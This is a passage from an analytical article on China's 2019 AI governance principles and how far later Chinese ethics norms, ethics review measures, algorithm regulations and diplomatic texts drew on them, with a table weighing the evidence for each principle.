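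In August 2019, within months of the Principles' publication, the face-swapping app ZAO provoked an outcry over privacy and copyright almost as soon as it came out. Regulators demanded changes from its parent company, and the authorities soon required online services to label content made with such techniques. The speed of this response supports the drafters' case, but MERICS links it to public anger and gives no indication that regulators used the Principles. Waiting for harm also means that some people are hurt before regulators act, and the Principles offer them no remedy.

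### Agile governance

The term "agile governance" is older than the Principles. The World Economic Forum defined it in a January 2018 paper as policy-making that is adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable, and that involves more than just governments. The official English translation of the Principles adds the words "adaptive and inclusive" to the eighth principle. The translators may have taken them from this definition, though both words are common in policy writing.

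Daly and colleagues called agile governance a "possibly novel" inclusion in a set of AI principles. They noted that the EU's expert group used a similar term, "agile policy-making", but did not make it one of its principles. The group used the term for methods such as regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Daly and colleagues thought agile governance suited China because laws there can take so long to pass that the technology changes before they do.

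Xue Lan gave a fuller account in June 2026 in *Agile Governance*, an interview for the Sinica podcast. Kuo introduced him as one of the concept's intellectual architects. Xue conceded that "agile" and "governance" make a "weird combination", since governance sounds formal and slow. He explained that regulators normally study a problem thoroughly, review the evidence, consult experts and the people affected, and then issue comprehensive rules, but AI has changed by the time they finish.

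In his view, regulators first have to accept that they can't cover everything or get everything right, and they have to move fast. Second, they should stop treating companies as enemies. Third, they should prefer light-touch tools.

Partnership with companies helps regulators because companies usually know more about their systems than officials do, but regulators may come to see problems as the companies see them. Zhu (2026), in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, identifies six main groups with a stake in Chinese AI policy. Their interests converge on building China's AI capabilities, compete over responsible AI, and conflict over generative AI. Zhu argues that trust between these groups will determine whether the agile approach remains immature or becomes a sustainable model that others might follow.

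The crackdown on technology companies in 2021 strained that trust. In July, for example, the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company Didi, days after it listed in New York. The China Project's *Red New Deal or Raw New Deal* (2021) counted at least 17 areas where regulators were intervening at the same time, and asked whether the campaign had a common framework or whether the process was too opaque to tell. In CSIS's *China's Tech Crackdown*, the China specialist Adam Segal linked the crackdown to the Party's aims on competition, inequality, innovation, cybersecurity and political stability, and described the new regulations as a way to exert party control.

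Kuo raised the crackdown with Xue as either a failure of the agile model or "agility of a different kind". It was quick, and the third principle already covered some of its targets, such as monopolies over data and platforms. But by Xue's own definition, speed is only part of agile governance. Pulling an app from every store is not a light-touch measure, and a company that has seen this happen to a competitor has good reason to be careful about what it tells officials. Most of the campaign also concerned business practices rather than AI, so it is better evidence of how the state treats technology companies than of how its AI rules work.

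Another difficulty is that Xue told People's Daily, in an interview published a month after the podcast, that the process of making laws and regulatory frameworks must be "rigorous, cautious, and deliberate", and that governance therefore tends to lag behind technology. This is compatible with his advice to move fast if quick, provisional measures fill the gap while legislators take their time. He also praised China for introducing laws and regulations quickly when a problem emerges.

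Revising rules after each mistake works for harms that people can notice and correct. But Xue named loss of control over AI as the most concerning risk, and warned of systems that keep improving themselves without human engineers. Regulators might not get a second chance with such a system, and he accepted that this kind of danger calls for preparation. The Committee had asked for research into future risks in the same paragraph as agile governance, but it did not explain how agile governance would deal with a mistake that officials could not reverse.

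## Did the principles shape later Chinese regulation?

Experts at the 2019 launch expected lawmakers to use the Principles as a framework. The best evidence that lawmakers did so would be a later text that cites the Principles or comes from the same drafters. Shared wording is weaker evidence, especially if the words are common. A long clause that reappears unchanged was probably copied, but a stock phrase proves little. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) reports that Xi Jinping had already used the adjectives "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in a 2018 speech, so a later rule with the same words may not have taken them from the Principles. A shared subject is the weakest evidence, because the 2017 AI Plan had already called for AI laws and ethical norms, and foreign guidelines also covered privacy and fairness.

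A missing citation does not rule out influence either. Chinese regulations normally cite the laws and higher-ranking documents that authorise them, and the principles, as an expert committee's advice, could not authorise a regulation.

### The Ethical Norms of 2021

The clearest case of influence is the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI ("the 2021 Ethical Norms"), which the same Committee published on 25 September 2021. The Committee wrote in the preamble that they implement the Principles "in a detailed manner". CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), gives the Committee's name slightly differently, as the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee.

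The Committee set six basic norms for everyone: advancing human welfare, promoting fairness and justice, protecting privacy and security, ensuring controllability and trustworthiness, strengthening accountability, and improving people's grasp of ethics. It then divided 18 specific requirements among those who manage, develop, supply and use AI, which made it clearer than in 2019 who should act. According to a list in slides hosted by TU Wien, for example, developers should improve the quality of their data and suppliers should prepare for emergencies. "Management" includes writing regulations and supervising companies, so the requirements clearly cover officials, who are required to exercise their power correctly. Agile governance is another management norm, and in the Chinese text the Committee added a warning against chasing quick results.

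The Committee also made human control much more explicit, saying that people should be able to shut down an AI system at any time and that humans always bear the final responsibility. However, it softened its position on abuse. In 2019 it had called for prohibiting both abuse and malicious use, but in 2021 it forbade only malicious use and asked users to avoid abuse.

Some of the new wording in the ethics text probably came from a binding law. The Committee wanted people to handle personal information according to "legality, propriety, necessity, and good faith", the same four standards as in the Personal Information Protection Law, which the legislature had passed five weeks earlier.

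CSET's translators note that the Committee specified no means of enforcement and no punishments. Even so, the Chongqing Science and Technology Bureau gave the 2021 Ethical Norms some official standing in December 2024, when it listed them with national laws and ministry rules as a basis for its guide to ethics review. The guide also covers the Committee's four categories: the management, development, supply and use of AI. This is a documented but indirect route from the Principles into government practice, in a single municipality.

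### From ethical norms to ethics review

China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) was working on a broader project at the same time. Its *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021), a draft from July of that year, proposed ethics reviews for risky research in any field. The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version, listed in the AGORA database as *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance* (2022). The final version closely resembles the draft, and Sheehan lists AI as one of its three areas of particular concern, along with the life sciences and medicine. The draft came from the MOST department that supervises research integrity, so although the Principles and the opinions both came from the same ministry, they had no authors in common as far as the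 record shows.

In September 2023, China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) and nine other bodies issued the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, which turned the 2022 opinions into a procedure. The measures cover experiments on people and animals as well as AI, which suggests that medical ethics committees were the main model. Article 1 of the Chinese text lists the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and those opinions as the measures' bases and does not mention the Principles.

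Separate measures for AI followed in spring 2026, also in trial form. Ten departments issued them, including MOST and the CAC, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, an article by SESEC, a European standardisation project in China. But the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had taken over the lead from MOST and is now in charge of AI ethics, while MOST coordinates the ethics of science as a whole.

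The 2026 measures very probably draw on the Committee's 2021 Ethical Norms. Article 3 of the Chinese text lists seven ethical principles. Five repeat the 2023 measures, and the other two, "protect privacy and security" and "ensure controllability and trustworthiness", match headings in the norms character for character. Article 1 also has the same string of aims as Article 1 of the norms: fairness, justice, harmony and security.

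The measures are linked less directly to the Principles themselves. In 2019 the two headings were "respect privacy" and "secure/safe and controllable", so the later drafters took the Committee's revised wording. The industry ministry, in its official explanation of the measures, traced them to the 2022 opinions, the 2023 measures and a Party meeting in July 2024, and mentioned neither of the Committee's texts.

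### How the 2026 review works

The measures apply to research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are all responsible for their own projects. The supermarket in the earlier example, which only installs a facial recognition system, would probably not need a review, but the company that develops the system might. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an English translation of the procedure, which normally runs as follows:

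1. The head of the project applies to the organisation's own ethics committee. An organisation without a suitable committee goes to an outside service centre, as does a researcher with no employer. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, tests and intended users, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
2. The committee chooses a general, simplified or emergency procedure. If a project is no riskier than everyday life, two members can review it under the simplified procedure. They must switch to the general one if they disagree or have doubts.
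3. Under the general procedure, at least five members meet, including specialists in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law.
4. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, asks for changes and a further review, or refuses. It can take longer over complicated cases. The applicant has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must decide again within seven working days if the appeal is well founded.
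5. After approval, the committee checks the project again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or stop it.

The reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. They ask whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the training data and design could cause discrimination, and whether users can intervene in the system. They also check that developers disclose the system's purpose and risks, protect private data and keep adequate logs. Some of these questions make terms in the Principles more concrete. For example, "traceable" now means that reviewers expect records of the data, algorithms and models at every stage.

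Three kinds of development need a second review by outside experts:

- systems integrating humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health.

For these projects, the organisation applies to the provincial authorities after its own committee gives initial approval. Centrally run companies and institutions apply to the responsible ministry instead. A panel of experts examines whether the committee's opinion is reasonable and complies with the rules, and reports within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and generally checks the project at least every six months.

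A city hospital that develops a system to adjust drug doses without asking a doctor would probably need both reviews, so it should allow about two months, or longer if the reviewers want changes. In a public emergency, the committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours, or within 36 hours if the project must also go to outside experts.

Organisations are exempt from the expert review if rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI already require registration or approval that includes an ethics check. Many systems that can influence public opinion already have to register under these CAC-led rules, so the CAC's process may replace the expert review for them.

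The measures have no penalties of their own, but officials can punish violations under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. A more basic weakness is that a committee inside the organisation proposing a project is usually the first to review it. The organisation must let the committee work independently, but it also provides the committee's staff and budget. There is little evidence yet of how strict these committees are. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that the industry ministry launched a pilot programme only in May 2026, starting in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones.

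### The CAC's rules on algorithms

Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, described three approaches in competing parts of the bureaucracy. The CAC wrote rules for online algorithms, mainly out of concern about public opinion. A think tank under the industry ministry worked on testing and certifying "trustworthy" AI. MOST published ethical guidelines and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. Sheehan thought the CAC had the clear upper hand. He considered MOST's approach the lightest of the three and out of step with the state's increasingly hands-on approach to technology.

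The history of the CAC's rules supports this view. In his 2023 paper, Sheehan traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" to a Party backlash against ByteDance's news apps, which used algorithms to decide what people read. The backlash came in 2017, two years before the Principles. The resulting provisions, in force since March 2022, require platforms to "actively transmit positive energy" and to adjust lists of trending topics by hand. They also created a registry where companies must file information about algorithms that can influence public opinion.

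Other parts of these provisions are closer to the Principles. Platforms must let users turn off personalised recommendations and may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, as the law firm Han Kun (2026) explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. Users can also ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests. But Sheehan found more immediate sources for several of the additions. The protections for workers, for example, followed reporting and research on how algorithms endangered food delivery riders.

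The rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-generated or altered media, grew out of the Party's concern about deepfakes and came into force in January 2023. Providers must label content that could mislead the public, check users' real names and keep the content in line with "the correct political direction". The CAC's interim measures on generative AI followed that August. They require providers to uphold core socialist values, use lawful training data and prevent discrimination. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment.

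MOST was one of the seven bodies that issued the generative AI measures, but it did not co-sign the recommendation or deep synthesis rules. In 2021 it also co-signed a three-year plan for governing algorithms. The plan encourages companies to set up ethics committees, which Sheehan thinks other ministries probably asked to include. Individual scholars may also have had some influence. The CAC often brings in experts from other ministries' think tanks, and Sheehan names Xue Lan among the notable scholars in the Chinese debate. None of this shows that the CAC's drafters used the Principles. Content control influenced the rules much more, and most of their overlap with the Principles is in subject matter.

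The regulators' method does resemble agile governance. The CAC finished the deep synthesis rules five days before the release of ChatGPT, found them inadequate for chatbots and published a new draft less than five months later. In *Progressive AI regulation*, the law professor Zhang Linghan (2026) describes a pattern of quick, targeted rules for each new problem, which by 2026 included emotional dependence on AI companions. Zhang explains the pattern as a response to concrete risks and does not credit the Committee.

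A general AI law would be a natural place to restate the Principles. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would start preparing one, but in April 2026 Zhang still described it as a future law. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that commits the state to improving ethical norms without naming any.

### The evidence for each principle

In the table, "strong" means the later text cites the Principles and has the same authors, "wording" means it shares some of the Committee's vocabulary, and "subject" means only the topic is the same. The last column lists what neither the 2023 nor the 2026 measures make mandatory.

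| Principle | 2021 Ethical Norms | 2026 ethics review measures | 2023 generative AI measures | No binding counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmony and friendliness | Strong: human welfare, human-machine harmony | Wording: human well-being | Subject: bans on harmful content | Human-machine harmony |
| 2. Fairness and justice | Strong: fairness, equal opportunity | Wording: fairness, bias and discrimination | Subject: preventing discrimination | Little |
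| 3. Inclusivity and sharing | Strong: shared benefits, help for vulnerable groups | Subject: inclusive access to resources | Subject: no monopolistic use of data or platforms | Regional gaps, digital divide |
| 4. Respect for privacy | Strong: consent, lawful use of data | Wording: a heading from the 2021 norms | Subject: limits on collecting user data | Little |
| 5. Secure/safe and controllable | Strong: control and trustworthiness | Wording: robustness, explainability, traceability | Subject: transparency, reliability | Little |
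| 6. Shared responsibility | Strong: accountability | Subject: responsible institutions, logs | Subject: providers' liability for content | Responsibilities of people affected by AI |
| 7. Open collaboration | Strong: inclusivity and openness | Subject: encouragement only | Subject: encouragement only | The whole principle |
| 8. Agile governance | Strong: named as a norm | Subject: repeated reviews | Subject: supervision by level of risk | Quick revision of rules, research on more advanced AI |

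Later binding rules cover the principles on fairness, privacy and safety most fully, because a regulator can require a company to test for bias or keep logs. Most of what those rules leave out would be work for governments, such as narrowing regional gaps or building an international framework, and ministries rarely write enforceable duties for themselves.

### China's diplomatic texts

The Committee's wording was best preserved in diplomacy. In November 2022, China submitted a position paper on AI ethics, available through AGORA as *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). The paper calls for agile governance, better ways to revoke consent to the use of personal data, and an international framework with "standards and norms" that fully respects each country's principles and practices. The seventh principle contains the same condition about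 respecting each country's principles and practices.

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2023, is even closer to the principles. Besides the clauses on human rights and interests and on personal information discussed earlier, its Chinese text repeats the Committee's four adjectives for AI systems (auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy) in the same order. Its passage on discrimination lists the same stages, from data acquisition to the application of products, and adds ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender as grounds. The Initiative also includes agile governance and a nearly identical clause about keeping AI on a beneficial course. Its demand that AI always remain under human control matches the 2021 Ethical Norms word for word.

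There are so many matches that the ministry's drafters almost certainly copied from the Committee, directly or through another text, although they did not name it. They also added themes the Committee had not raised, such as opposition to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development.

The Initiative may in turn have carried the Committee's language into technical standards. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, presented its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way of implementing the Initiative. A second version followed in 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Alibaba, Huawei and leading research laboratories were among the contributors. In May 2026 TC260 released a guideline on the ethics and safety of AI applications. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes its main themes as human-centred development,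 AI for good and human leadership over AI. The first two are slogans in the Initiative but do not appear in the Principles, so the Initiative is the more likely source.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats fewer and shorter phrases from the principles. These include "safety and controllability", "open cooperation" and "misuse and abuse". It also calls for AI that saves resources and is environmentally friendly, but this is a stock phrase in Chinese policy. The plan does not mention agile governance and refers instead to the United Nations' Pact for the Future and its annex, the Global Digital Compact. The same two UN texts provide the framework for a plan on international AI ethics that China released in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026).
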